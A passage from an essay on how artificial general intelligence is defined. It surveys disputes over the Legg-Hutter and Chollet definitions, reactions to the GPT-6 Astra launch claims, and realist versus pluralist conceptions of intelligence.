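The example supports their point about human limits, but it doesn't give them an objective standard. They now compare Carlsen with the best current programs instead of with other people. Perfect play would be a standard independent of both groups, but nobody knows how far Carlsen or the programs are from it.

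According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Elon Musk and the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis reply that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis calls human brains "extremely general" because, like a Turing machine, they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

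Each side's standard makes the answer too easy. With unlimited time and memory, even a cheap laptop could run any program, so Hassabis's standard does little to show what is special about people. If we count all possible problems instead, every finite system would fail nearly all of them, because nearly all of them have no pattern, as in the No Free Lunch theorems. People can learn a great variety of things, as Hassabis argues, but within limits, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue. Whether to call that variety "general" depends on the range of problems being considered.

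Goldfeder and colleagues also reject existing definitions of AGI. They call Legg and Hutter's infeasible because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. But Legg and Hutter did not set a high score as a goal, and their formula can measure agents that fall far short of the maximum. Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet's definition inconsistent because he says human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Chollet avoids inconsistency by requiring evaluators to state a scope.

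Their alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. The definition still uses human performance as a yardstick, and somebody has to decide which tasks are important.

### Verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might come to see the model as the arrival of AGI. He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company didn't officially call the model AGI.

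Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived." Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". AGI Society found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

Standards for AGI already existed. OpenAI's own charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Astra could meet one of these standards and fail the other, so no one can check the claim that "Astra is AGI" until someone specifies the standard.

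Some experts doubted that the available tests could settle whether AGI had been achieved. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. Johnson doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That argument supports withholding a verdict rather than concluding that Astra falls short.

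Stating a definition doesn't guarantee agreement. In a *Nature* commentary, Chen and colleagues called some AI systems generally intelligent. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, accuses them of changing what AGI has historically meant. It cites Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the original standard and argues that current systems lack the flexibility and reliability it requires.

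Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to judging intelligence by behaviour alone, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even among photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they reason as people do. This may be a fair objection to some tests, but it is hard to reconcile with the appeal to Legg and Hutter, whose definition considers only behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can use that definition to require success in more environments, but not to require a particular kind of process.

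### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many such disagreements to two views of intelligence. Realists think that all intelligent systems share a single universal process, which scientists can discover, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists think that there are many kinds of intelligence, each inseparable from the body and surroundings in which it developed, and that ranking different systems is impossible or meaningless.

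A desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, which suits a landscape without landmarks but would work badly in a forest. Pluralists say the ant and a person crossing a forest are solving different problems. Realists reply that both are solving the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty, in different ways.

The two camps also disagree about what it means that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Realists attribute this correlation to a single underlying capacity, while pluralists treat it as a useful statistic that may not correspond to anything in the mind.

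Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If a species is intelligent whenever its way of coping suits its surroundings, nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes one species from another.

Oldenburg and colleagues group Chollet with Legg and Hutter as realists. They see ARC as an attempt at a universal test that compares different systems on one scale and reduces intelligence to a single score. This reading has some support, since Chollet applies the same formula to every system and ARC Prize publishes rankings that put models and people on the same scale.

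But Chollet rejects a single absolute scale and compares systems only over a scope they share. By Oldenburg and colleagues' criteria, qualified comparisons such as "more intelligent at this task" belong in the middle of the spectrum. They also list ConceptARC as a pluralist test, although its puzzles have the same format as ARC's. ConceptARC is about understanding abstract concepts, whereas they take ARC to measure intelligence as a whole. That accurately describes how people often use ARC scores, but not Chollet's definition.

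Even Legg and Hutter don't fit the realist description perfectly. They wanted one scale for all agents, but their definition doesn't require intelligent agents to share a process. Oldenburg and colleagues combine the beliefs that intelligence is real and that it is a single thing, and say that the two usually go together in AI research. But a pluralist could accept the first and reject the second, holding that an ant's skill at navigation and a person's skill at planning are both real properties of the animals that have them, while refusing to combine them into a single quantity.
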